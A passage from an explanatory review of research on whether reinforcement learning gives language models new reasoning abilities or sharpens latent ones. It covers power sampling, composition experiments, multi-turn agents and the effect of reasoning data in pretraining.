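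One of the base model's faulty solutions still reached the right answer. The problem was to find the probability that an octagon with corners randomly coloured red or blue can be rotated so that every blue corner lands where a red one was. The base model counted the suitable colourings with zero to four blue corners as 1, 8, 20, 40 and 46. The correct counts are 1, 8, 28, 56 and 22, but both lists add up to 115. This coincidence suggests that the model might have remembered the total. If so, memorisation rather than a lucky guess inflated pass@k.

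Reading so many chains by hand was impractical, so Wen and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, to judge them. The model checked each chain three times for missing steps and for errors in calculation, logic and concepts. They report results for chains that passed at least one check, at least two, or all three. They also read some of the model's judgements on the hardest problems and found it fairly reliable.

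Running the check three times removes random mistakes, but it won't catch a kind of error the judge always overlooks. The judge might also treat a short chain with skipped steps as incomplete, which would count against a base model that writes tersely. On the hardest problems, a base model may have only one or two sound chains in 1,024, so wrongly rejecting them could remove the problem from its score. Wrongly approving a chain would have the opposite effect, since one approval is enough to count a problem as solved. The result also comes from one pair of models. In Yang's check of physics solutions, only five of 144 apparent discoveries remained, which suggests that many such gains disappear with more sampling even when someone examines the reasoning.

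Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for the final answer can favour sound reasoning. Suppose half of a model's chains are sound, and sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 30% of the time. The average reward is then 0.6 and its standard deviation 0.49, so under GRPO a sound chain scores +0.61 on average and an unsound one −0.61. Training therefore makes sound chains more common. This works only if the model already writes some sound chains, so RLVR could make reasoning more reliable this way, but the argument doesn't show that it creates reasoning the base model lacked.

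### Drawing likelier answers from the same model

Pass@k requires an answer key to pick out the one correct attempt among hundreds. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tested whether a base model's own probabilities could replace the answer key. They changed only how they sampled answers and kept the weights and prompt the same.

Their method is designed to draw each complete answer x with probability proportional to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the answer's original probability and α is greater than 1. This shifts probability toward answers that were already likely. With α = 4, the value they used, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

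Lowering the temperature sharpens each token's probabilities separately, without regard to what follows, so it is not equivalent to sharpening the distribution over whole answers. Suppose a solution to Natalia's problem can begin with "April", which has a probability of 0.4 and one continuation, or "Natalia", which has a probability of 0.6 and six continuations, each with a total probability of 0.1. With α = 4, low-temperature sampling weights the two beginnings by 0.4⁴ and 0.6⁴, so "April" is chosen only 16% of the time. Sharpening the distribution over whole answers weights them by 0.4⁴ and 6 × 0.1⁴, so "April" is chosen 98% of the time. It therefore favours a beginning that leads to one very likely solution over a beginning that leads to many unlikely ones.

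Nobody can calculate these probabilities directly, because that would mean adding up p(x)^α over every possible answer. Karan and Du approximate them with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that only needs to compare two answers at a time:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. The algorithm picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
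3. The algorithm accepts the new version with probability min(1, p(new)^α q(old) / p(old)^α q(new)), where q is the probability of writing that version in step 2. Dividing by q(new) corrects for texts that the rewriting step produces especially often.
4. After ten rounds of rewriting, the model adds the next block.

The table compares this method, power sampling, with GRPO training on MATH. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems. Scores are percentages for single answers.

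| Model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
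| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

On MATH500, power sampling came within four points of GRPO for both Qwen models. Low temperature alone produced most of the improvement over the base models, and power sampling added another six to eight points. On HumanEval, power sampling beat the GRPO models, which were trained only on mathematics. Its huge lead for Phi, an instruction-tuned model, is less impressive because GRPO training had made that model worse at programming. When Karan and Du drew k answers per MATH500 problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling beat GRPO for every k above 1 and matched the base model at large k.

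This method requires extra computation for every answer. With N rewrites per block of B tokens, an answer of T tokens requires generating about NT²/(4B) tokens. For the average MATH500 answer of 679 tokens, that is 8.84 times the usual number. The multiple grows with length, so a 6,500-token answer with the same settings would require about 85 times the usual number. Later methods reduce this computation. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports comparable accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed, and *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the rewriting where the model is least certain.

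Power sampling is the most direct evidence that reasoning can be latent in the sense that sampling alone can elicit it. It uses no rewards, examples or second model, so everything in the answers comes from the base model's weights. By contrast, a tiny update might add information, a steering vector has to be derived from some source, and pass@k relies on a grader to recognise correct answers. The power sampling results also show that, on these tests, correct answers tend to be among those to which the model assigns the highest probability.

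That could partly reflect memorisation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of the MATH500 problems word for word, and power sampling favours high-probability text such as memorised solutions. Karan and Du's tests also don't show whether the method works on problems that need much longer solutions.

### Power sampling on harder problems

Zhang and colleagues tried power sampling on MATH500 and AIME with newer models and a limit of 8,192 tokens. On MATH500, it raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.5 points over ordinary sampling for Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. That was only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning, whereas power sampling achieved most of that gain in Karan and Du's experiments. Part of the difference comes from the baseline, since Zhang and colleagues' ordinary samples already used a temperature of 0.6. Power sampling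 also didn't widen the range of problems that Qwen3-4B could solve. With eight attempts per problem, the model solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once using power sampling and 408 using ordinary sampling.

Power sampling gave no consistent gain on AIME. It raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the 2025 problems from 9.6% to 13.8%, but always choosing the likeliest token did just as well. Qwen3-8B got slightly worse on both years tested. With power sampling, the share of AIME answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

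Ten rewrites per block may be too few to approximate the sharpened distribution over such long answers. But the repetition suggests a flaw in the distribution itself, which more rewriting would not fix. Repeated text is very predictable, so it gets a high probability whether or not it helps solve the problem.

A much simpler change, to the first word of the answer, helped more. The trained 4-billion-parameter model opened its answers with "Alright", which was never the base model's most likely first word. When Zhang and colleagues made the base model start with "Alright" and continue unaided, its AIME score rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning. Changing one word therefore brought out some of the model's ability on these problems, but sharpening would probably have made that opening rarer.

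## Can reinforcement learning build strategies the base model lacked?

A model can seem to gain a new ability when it has only become more reliable at each step, because the success rates of successive steps multiply. A model that gets each of 20 independent steps right 70% of the time completes the solution in about 0.08% of attempts. At 95% per step, it does so in 36%.

To show that reinforcement learning has taught a model a new strategy, researchers have to rule out the possibility that the model only got better at individual steps. This is very hard with a commercial model, because nobody outside the developer knows what was in its pretraining data. Most of the useful evidence comes from invented tasks, where researchers can control the training data.

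### Practising single steps

Wang and colleagues tested the step argument in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* with four algebraic systems. In one, each element is three letters, and combining two elements adds the alphabet positions of corresponding letters, counting A as 0 and returning to A after Z. For example, A,C,Z combined with B,B,C gives B,D,B. The others involve journeys in code, knitting instructions that can cancel each other, and moves of a Rubik's cube. The researchers trained the models with 100 steps of GRPO on single operations only, then tested them on chains of operations.

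On the problems that met their criterion, the models went from no successes in 128 attempts to an average success rate of about 60%. To check whether improvement on individual steps explained this, they gave the models each step of a chain separately and multiplied the success rates. The product predicted success on the whole chain well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

The shorter the chain of operations, the more each step had to improve. Wang and colleagues treat 128 failures as evidence that the success rate is below about 2.3%. For a chain of five operations, that means a success rate of up to 47% per step, which has to rise to 90% for the whole chain to succeed 60% of the time. For a chain of two, the rate per step has to rise from at most 15% to 77%, which is closer to learning the operation than to refining it. The overall figure of 22.6% newly solvable problems includes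 both short and long chains.

The training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had previously mastered, probably because GRPO maximises the average reward and doesn't protect any particular skill.

Each chain in these tests repeats one system's operation, much like adding up a column of numbers, so the models hardly had to learn to combine anything.

### Combining different functions

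Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested a harder form of combination. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings, for example by reordering or removing characters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write solutions with the definitions in view. They then fine-tuned it on the correct solutions with the definitions removed, so that it had to remember what each name meant, and showed it only the names from then on.

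For the next stage, Yuan and colleagues split the functions into two groups, trained the model with GRPO on problems from one group, and tested it on combinations from the other. Training on single functions brought accuracy on single functions to about 90%. If errors on individual functions were the only cause of failure, the model should then have solved about 81% of problems that nest two functions and 73% of those that nest three. It solved fewer than 25% of the two-function problems and almost none of the three-function problems, a gap too large for those errors to explain.

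After training on pairs, by contrast, the model reached 64% accuracy on new pairs. Its accuracy also rose from 5% to around 30% on triples and from 1% to 15% on problems with four functions, though it had never trained on either length. Errors such as ignoring one of the functions became much rarer, and most of the remaining mistakes came from getting a single function wrong.

Yuan and colleagues compared this with rejection fine-tuning, in which the model writes several solutions and then trains by SFT on those that reach the right answer. Trained this way on the same pairs, the model scored only 15% on new pairs and never more than 2.6% on triples. So the model needed practice at combining functions, but the training method also mattered.

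The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. One model already knew the basic Countdown operations but had never trained on combined Countdown problems. After training on string pairs, it reached 35% on Countdown problems one level above pairs.

The ability to combine functions may not have been new. The starting model already got 5% of triples right, although Yuan and colleagues report large gains even on hard problems where its pass@k was near zero. Llama's pretraining data also included a lot of computer code, in which nested functions are common. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) argue in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* that in a large pretrained model, learning to combine skills is hard to separate from strengthening patterns of combination learned in pretraining.

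In other experiments too, training on separate skills was often a poor way to teach models to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often exceeded 69% on each, but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed two together. On problems that called for a different kind of solution, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports transfer in the opposite direction, with training on combined tasks also improving the individual skills.

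The structure of a solution also affects how well a model learns to find it. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tracked which kinds of expression a model could find for Countdown. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems with more numbers than it had trained on and found expression structures it had not seen in training. It learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and remained weak on expressions nested to the right, such as a × (b + (c − d)). This may be because the model writes from left to right, so it must choose *a* before it has worked out the rest.

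### When the same training achieves nothing

Yuan and colleagues' result does not always hold. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models first learned through SFT to evaluate and invert functions in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. They then trained with reinforcement learning on problems that chained three to five of these tasks. Models improved a lot if SFT had included some two-task chains, but not at all if it had covered only the separate tasks, even though they could do each one.

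*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar failure with chains of four string functions. With direct reinforcement learning, accuracy stayed below 3% even after 80 million tokens. Supervised fine-tuning on combined functions as a warm-up brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with half the token budget. On an easier set of functions that keep the string's length, accuracy was 48% after the warm-up and 61% after reinforcement learning.

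A lack of rewards probably explains this. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains a correct one about 15% of the time. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, that falls to 0.16%, and nearly all the training computation goes to groups with no correct attempt, from which the model learns nothing. Yuan and colleagues' model solved some combined problems from the start, so some of its attempts earned rewards.

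In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu tried to predict which of these outcomes would follow. Qu proposed measuring, before reinforcement learning, how often the model produces complete solutions and whether it can do each part when told what to do. If the model does well on both, reinforcement learning should make it succeed more often. If it can do the parts but almost never produces a complete solution, it may first need examples of how to combine them. If it can't do one of the parts, it has to learn that part first.

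Qu prepared some models that knew both string operations and others that had learned only F (moving the first digit to the end), and gave some models 100 or 300 worked examples of chains. The table shows pass@64, in percent, on 150 new chains before and after reinforcement learning. The scores after reinforcement learning are averages over three runs.

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
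|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 chains | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 chains | 3.3 → 37.6 | 2.0 → 24.2 | 9.3 → 55.1 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 50.0 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 chains | 18.0 → 48.2 | 63.3 → 99.1 | 7.3 → 32.2 |
| F and G, then 300 chains | 89.3 → 100 | 98.7 → 99.8 | 53.3 → 97.1 |

In 17 of the 18 cases, reinforcement learning helped if and only if the model had previously solved any of the new chains in 64 attempts. The exception was the Gemma model that had occasionally solved training problems. Whether a model knew the separate parts was a much weaker predictor. The three models that had learned only F and then seen 300 chains still scored close to zero when asked for G alone, so a test of separate parts would have wrongly predicted that they wouldn't improve. Yet they used G correctly inside some chains, and reinforcement learning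 improved all of them. Qu acknowledges that the second measurement has not yet been shown to improve on the first.

These results are consistent with reinforcement learning creating new abilities, because many models eventually solved chains they had failed 64 times. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for instance, went from 7.3% to 32.2% after learning both operations and being shown 100 chains. Reinforcement learning needed a few initial successes, but it improved performance well beyond the problems where they occurred.

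### Problems just out of reach

The same pattern appears when researchers control pretraining itself. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems about quantities such as the number of animals in a zoo. Each problem took two to ten arithmetic operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step and the final answer were right, which rules out lucky guesses.

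On problems as long as those in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, the same pattern Yue and colleagues found on mathematics benchmarks. On longer problems, the result depended on how hard the training problems were. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could occasionally solve, improved pass@128 both at that length and at 15 to 20 operations, where the original model scored close to zero. The largest reported gain was 42%. Gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard for the model.

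Zhang and colleagues argue that this reconciles the two sides of the dispute. Standard mathematics tests resemble material that the base model knows well from pretraining, so it can already solve them given many samples, and reinforcement learning adds little at large k. The model has more to learn from reinforcement learning on invented tasks.

More reliable steps could still explain the gains. A model that gets each operation right 60% of the time will almost certainly solve a five-operation problem within 128 attempts, but it has only about a 2% chance of solving a 17-operation problem in as many attempts. At 90% per operation, it solves the longer problem in 17% of attempts. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can help a model solve longer problems, but the model need not have learned a new strategy to do so.

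In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested how much exposure to a new setting a model needs in pretraining before reinforcement learning can transfer a skill to it. Pretraining covered problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, such as animals and zoos, but only two-operation problems in another, such as teachers and schools. Reinforcement learning then used equal numbers of problems from both. The skill did not transfer when the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but at 1% it transferred even to problems with 20 operations. That small share may still be substantial practice, since 1% of 10 billion tokens is 100 million.

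Developers can also train a model on additional material between pretraining and reinforcement learning, a stage known as mid-training. Zhang and colleagues did this using next-token prediction on problems near the limit of the model's ability. With total computation fixed, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone. Some apparent limits of reinforcement learning may therefore come from a lack of suitable training beforehand.

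### Shortcuts that were never in the training text

Abdulsalam and colleagues designed a task that a model could not solve just by getting better at individual steps. Their small transformer worked with an alphabet of 20 letters and rules for expanding a letter into a string, such as b into dff, or contracting the string back to the letter. They pretrained the model from scratch on long sequences of single replacements, each written out in full. The model then had to contract a word to one particular letter.

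The model could write at most 256 tokens. At the lowest difficulty, the shortest solution made of single contractions just fits. Each level needs one more contraction than the level below, so from level 2 upwards even the shortest such solution is too long, and the model has to find a shortcut.

Abdulsalam and colleagues sampled the pretrained model 1,024 times on 16 problems at each level. It solved ten at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3, and none at levels 4 and 5. After GRPO training that stopped at level 3, the model could solve problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts.

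Since the rules are known, a program could classify every step the model wrote. Early in training, successful solutions consisted mostly of single contractions. From about 5,000 training iterations, the model increasingly merged several contractions into one step. For example, given rules that contract ae to c and bc to a, it learned to turn bae directly into a. Later it began to perform independent contractions in the same step, such as turning dffae into bc. By about 12,500 iterations, merged contractions outnumbered single ones. Most of the merged contractions had appeared at earlier checkpoints, so the model was reusing shortcuts it had already learned.

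The merged steps are good evidence that reinforcement learning taught the model a new procedure, because pretraining contained none and improving the single steps could not have saved enough space. But the token limit makes the change look larger than it is. With a longer limit, the pretrained model might have solved some of the harder problems one contraction at a time, so the results show only that it lacked a shorter way to write the solution.

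The experiment also suggests why rejection fine-tuning did worse, as it had for Yuan and colleagues. The reward checked only the format and the final letter, so an attempt could contain an invalid shortcut and still count as correct. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in two of the successes and nine of the failures. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the successes, including the two with the shortcut. GRPO gives each success +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so the shortcut gets 2 × 1.73 − 9 × 0.58, or about −1.8, and becomes less likely. In the experiment, rejection fine-tuning produced a great many invalid shortcuts, while GRPO produced fewer invalid shortcuts and more valid ones.

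Under some kinds of pretraining, the shortcuts never became established. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often one contraction followed another in the pretraining text. When contractions rarely came in succession, the model did not reliably learn to merge them, and adding more scattered contractions did not help. The model evidently needed to see successive contractions during pretraining, even though it was never shown how to merge them.

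To test a real language model, researchers taught Qwen3-4B to simplify circuits made of logic gates, one gate at a time, with unfamiliar symbols in place of the gates' names. The model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted the token limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. All of these solutions used at least one valid shortcut.

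The shortcuts worked with new variable names, so the model had not just memorised strings. It also learned a shortcut that training had never required. "X or (exactly one of Y and Y)" always equals X, because the part in brackets is always false, and the model applied this correctly to seven of nine circuits. But Qwen3-4B's pretraining data probably included such identities under their usual names, so reinforcement learning may have connected old knowledge to new symbols. That cannot explain the small transformer's results.

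### Longer training on ordinary problems

The same thing is harder to show in a general-purpose reasoning model. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues argue that prolonged reinforcement learning can make a model solve problems that it previously could not solve even with extensive sampling. Later tests give this claim limited support. In sampling tests by Wu, Xuan and colleagues, the second version of ProRL solved some problems that the starting model did not, though the starting model may have missed some or all of these by chance. ProRL failed on far more problems that the starting model had solved.

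Giving the starting model more attempts at the problems solved only after training would show how many were out of its reach, as Yang's check did for physics. Any larger training run needs the same check. If a developer publishes only the trained model's score, readers can't tell how often the model could have solved the same problems before training.

### Models that act in several rounds

Agents (language models that use tools and respond to the results) might benefit more from reinforcement learning. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the nationality of a film's director. The agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality, so an agent limited to one search per attempt can't find the answer that way, however many attempts it makes.

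They therefore measured pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt can use the tool for at most T rounds. With T = 0, this is ordinary pass@k. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions in two ways, by SFT on scripted solutions and by GRPO. The table shows how many of 100 test problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt where search was available.

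| Problems | Before training | After SFT | After GRPO | GRPO gained / lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 / 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 / 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 / 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do, specifically on questions where one search must inform the next. They also found that its lead over the original model grew with k, the opposite of the usual pattern in mathematics. But the agent gained five questions and lost one whether the searches were dependent or independent, so these counts don't link the improvement to dependent searches. The counts are also small: if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. For both kinds of question together, the split is ten to two,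 and one at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

The contrast with SFT on dependent searches is sharper. GRPO solved nine questions that SFT did not, and SFT solved one that GRPO did not. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to the training method, because both models were trained on the same questions. But the solutions differed, since SFT copied scripts built from annotations while GRPO learned from the model's own attempts.

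The paper's analysis of what changed is more modest than its conclusion. Training mostly made the agent better at using what it found and had less effect on what it searched for. Training also favoured strategies that the original model already used some of the time.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tested agents on longer tasks: crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, writing programs over several turns, calling tools, and querying databases. When given the full number of turns, the trained agents stayed ahead of the untrained ones as the number of attempts grew. The advantage depended on having enough turns, as shown by these scores for Qwen3-4B with eight attempts per problem.

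| Task (full turn limit) | Original, quarter of the turns | GRPO, quarter of the turns | Original, all turns | GRPO, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake (70) | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
| Programming (10) | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
| Tool calls (24) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| Database queries (10) | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |

To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put the original and trained agents in the same situations and compared their next actions. The trained agent chose better than the original in only 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of those on the lake, but it chose better in about two-thirds of cases after a deliberate mistake. After such mistakes, it crossed the lake in 51.3% of cases, compared with 38.6% for the original agent, and completed 38.5% of the programs, compared with 22.9%.

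Take the model from the start of the section, which gets each of 20 steps right 70% of the time, and suppose that after a mistake it can use one extra turn to attempt a repair that works 80% of the time. Each step then succeeds 94% of the time, which raises the success rate for the whole task from 0.08% to 29%, even though the first try at each step is no better. A typical success takes about 25 turns. With a limit of 20 turns, the model has no room for repairs, and its success rate is 0.08% again.

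The agents depend on extra turns partly because of how they were trained. Zhu and colleagues varied the turn limit during training. With a quarter of the usual turns, the resulting agents scored an average of 7.5 points higher than agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and they did no worse at the full limit. Agents that can't count on extra turns seem to learn to choose more carefully the first time.

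Recovering from mistakes is a strategy in the ordinary sense, and it improves results in a way that better single steps do not, but the original agent could already do it in more than a third of the positions on the lake. The original agent also assigned the trained agent's individual actions probabilities close to those it assigned its own, although whole successful sequences were much more probable under the trained agent. Reinforcement learning seems to have made an existing ability more reliable over many turns. By contrast, the merged contractions in Abdulsalam and colleagues' small transformer had no counterpart in its pretraining text.

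## Does training on reasoning data beat training on general text, and up to what size?

In Abdulsalam and colleagues' study, a small transformer reliably learned to merge contractions only if its pretraining text had often shown one contraction after another. If ordinary language models depend on their pretraining text in a similar way, reasoning data (text that contains worked solutions or chains of thought) should teach them to reason better than general text does. That would count against the view that ordinary language supplies all of a model's reasoning and that later training only brings it out.

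### Where the figure of 300 billion comes from

In sorenjan's Hacker News thread about Morris and colleagues' paper, a user called a-t-c-g replied to a commenter who had inferred latent reasoning from near-linearity. a-t-c-g agreed that some reasoning seems to be latent in the structure of language, but said that models trained on reasoning-focused data still do better than models trained only on general text. In a footnote, a-t-c-g limited the claim to "at least up to 300B parameters, based on the models we've tested."

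The user did not name the models, the training data or the tests, or say who "we" are. Three minutes earlier, the same user had said that in internal benchmarks, fine-tuned reasoning models sometimes do as well as prompted frontier models at a twentieth of the cost, within a narrow range of uses. If the claim rests on those benchmarks, they don't test it, because no frontier model is trained on general text alone. The user also recommended a company, cartesien.io, for custom reasoning data, without saying whether they had any connection to it. The figure does not seem to come from a published study.

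The claim is therefore unverified. Even if it is accurate, 300 billion parameters was only the largest size the user's group tried, and nothing in the comment suggests that the advantage ends there.

The question predates the thread. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists studies that credit reasoning traces, code or instruction tuning with improving reasoning, and calls for research into how much each contributes. Several groups have since run controlled experiments on much smaller models.

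### Reasoning data from the start of pretraining

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, pretrained four eight-billion-parameter models from scratch on one trillion tokens each. They trained one model only on a general corpus. For the other three, they replaced 20% of that corpus, or about 200 billion tokens, with questions and reasoned answers.

These questions and answers came from two collections. The larger one has 336 billion tokens and covers mathematics, code, science and general reasoning, with answers that average about 550 tokens. The smaller one has 1.2 million examples, mostly mathematical, in which stronger models wrote chains of thought averaging more than 10,000 tokens. One model was pretrained with the larger collection, one with the smaller, and one with both. Akter and colleagues then fine-tuned all four models on the long chains from the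 smaller collection. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The prompts for the tests after pretraining included a few worked examples.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | GSM8K, after pretraining | GSM8K, after SFT | MATH500, after pretraining | MATH500, after SFT | AIME 2024, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 81.2 | 34.6 | 69.9 | 8.1 |
| Smaller collection | 65.2 | 86.6 | 40.0 | 79.1 | 18.3 |
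| Larger collection | 82.7 | 91.1 | 68.4 | 87.5 | 35.2 |
| Both | 85.1 | 92.8 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 41.9 |

Reasoning data clearly helped with mathematics. It made almost no difference on tests of common sense and reading comprehension, where all four models averaged between 75.6% and 76.8% after pretraining.

The general corpus included mathematics and code, and the model trained on it alone solved 60% of GSM8K problems. The experiment therefore measures what purpose-made reasoning data adds to a corpus that already contains a good deal of technical material.

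The smaller collection's weak effect might come mostly from repetition and a short context window rather than the quality of its examples. At 10,000 tokens each, its 1.2 million examples total about 12 billion tokens, so each would have been repeated about 17 times to fill 200 billion. The model also processed at most 8,192 tokens at a time during pretraining, which is less than the average chain.

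Akter and colleagues trained two of the fine-tuned models further with GRPO. After this training, the model pretrained without reasoning data averaged 37.9% over eight benchmarks, and the model pretrained with both collections averaged 56.7%, almost 19 points higher. On AIME the lead was about 25 points according to the results table, though the paper's text gives 39.

They also write that the advantage "widens at every stage of post-training", but their detailed scores don't support this. The lead on the same eight benchmarks was 20.8 points after SFT, so reinforcement learning narrowed it slightly.

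Part of the lead comes from the baseline getting worse. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, the model without reasoning data scored 61.7% after pretraining, 52.1% after SFT and 41.1% after reinforcement learning. The model with reasoning data went from 65.4% to 73.5% and then 72.9%. The baseline probably had trouble finishing long answers or stating them in a form the grader accepted, rather than having lost a third of its knowledge. After SFT it scored 15.9% on GPQA-Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, so it probably gave no usable answer to many of the questions. The lead on mathematics is probably too large for this problem to explain fully, but some of the 19 points probably reflect how well each model handled long answers.

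### Could more fine-tuning close the gap?

Akter and colleagues tested whether more fine-tuning would let a model pretrained without reasoning data catch up with models pretrained with it. Doubling that model's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data raised its average over four categories (mathematics, science, code and following instructions) from 29.9% to 34.0%. This was still below the models with reasoning data in pretraining, which scored between 37.3% and 51.0% after ordinary SFT.

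The paper gives the gain from doubling as 7.4 points, while a web summary by Akter and colleagues gives 4.1. The 4.1 figure is the fair one, because the 7.4 is measured from 26.6%, apparently the baseline's average over three fine-tuning sets, two of which worked much less well.

Doubling left the baseline 17 points behind the best model but only 3.3 points behind the weakest, and most of that smaller gap came from a single programming benchmark. The baseline was slightly ahead in science. The evidence that the baseline fails to catch up is therefore convincing for the larger collection but much less so for the smaller one.

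The test also didn't equalise the amount of reasoning data. SFT used 4.8 million examples, or about 48 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens each. Doubling SFT added another 48 billion, while the other models' pretraining included 200 billion tokens of reasoning data. We can't tell from this whether the baseline would have matched the other models if it had been trained on as much reasoning data, or whether it matters that the data come early.

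More fine-tuning isn't always better, and collections of worked answers that are useful at one stage of training can apparently be harmful at another. When Akter and colleagues used the larger collection for SFT instead of the long chains, the average score of the three models with reasoning data in pretraining fell from 45.0% to 31.5%. These models' mathematics scores were then about ten points lower than those of the baseline fine-tuned on long chains.

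One finding seems to demonstrate latent ability directly. After pretraining, the model trained on both collections had the same average score, 64.1%, as the model trained on only the larger one. After identical SFT, it scored 4.3 points higher. Akter and colleagues describe this as high-quality data having a latent effect that fine-tuning unlocks. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* proposes a mathematical model in which diverse, balanced pretraining data builds "hidden" abilities that post-training can activate.

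The averages were equal, but the model with both collections was better at GSM8K and programming and almost nine points worse on MATH500. The fine-tuning examples were the same long chains that were already in its pretraining data, so it may simply have benefited from training on them again. Fine-tuning also used nearly five million examples, so the result doesn't show that a small update would have brought out the same ability.

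### How much reasoning data is too much?

With a fixed training budget, adding worked solutions means training on less general text. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, using invented facts about people. A single fact might be that Ana's teacher is Ben. A reasoning trace links several facts, for example from Ana to her teacher Ben to Ben's sister, and names each person along the way. Every fact appeared on its own in training, but only some also appeared in traces. Each test question required at least one fact that had never appeared in a trace.

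In every reported setting, training on a mixture of single facts and traces beat training on either kind alone. The single facts alone covered everything the questions required, so a model trained only on them lacked practice in combining them. Knowing the parts was also not enough in Qu's experiments with string operations.

For a simplified model with linear attention, Huang and colleagues derived how much weight the single facts should get in training:

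β = 1 / (2 − z + √(z² − z + 1))

Here z is the number of steps in a chain multiplied by the share of facts that appear in traces. If chains have two steps and traces cover half the facts, z is 1 and β is 0.5. With four steps and 90% coverage, z is 3.6 and β is about 0.62. Longer chains therefore require more single facts. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because long traces use more of the budget, which makes broad coverage of the facts more valuable.

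They then pretrained a language model with 150 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, a mix of web pages about mathematics and a collection of worked solutions. They measured the model's perplexity (lower is better) on the solutions to GSM8K's test problems.

| Share of worked solutions | Perplexity on GSM8K solutions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.96 |
| 10% | 5.02 |
| 20% | 4.99 |
| 50% | 5.86 |
| 80% | 8.57 |
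| 100% | 1,831 |

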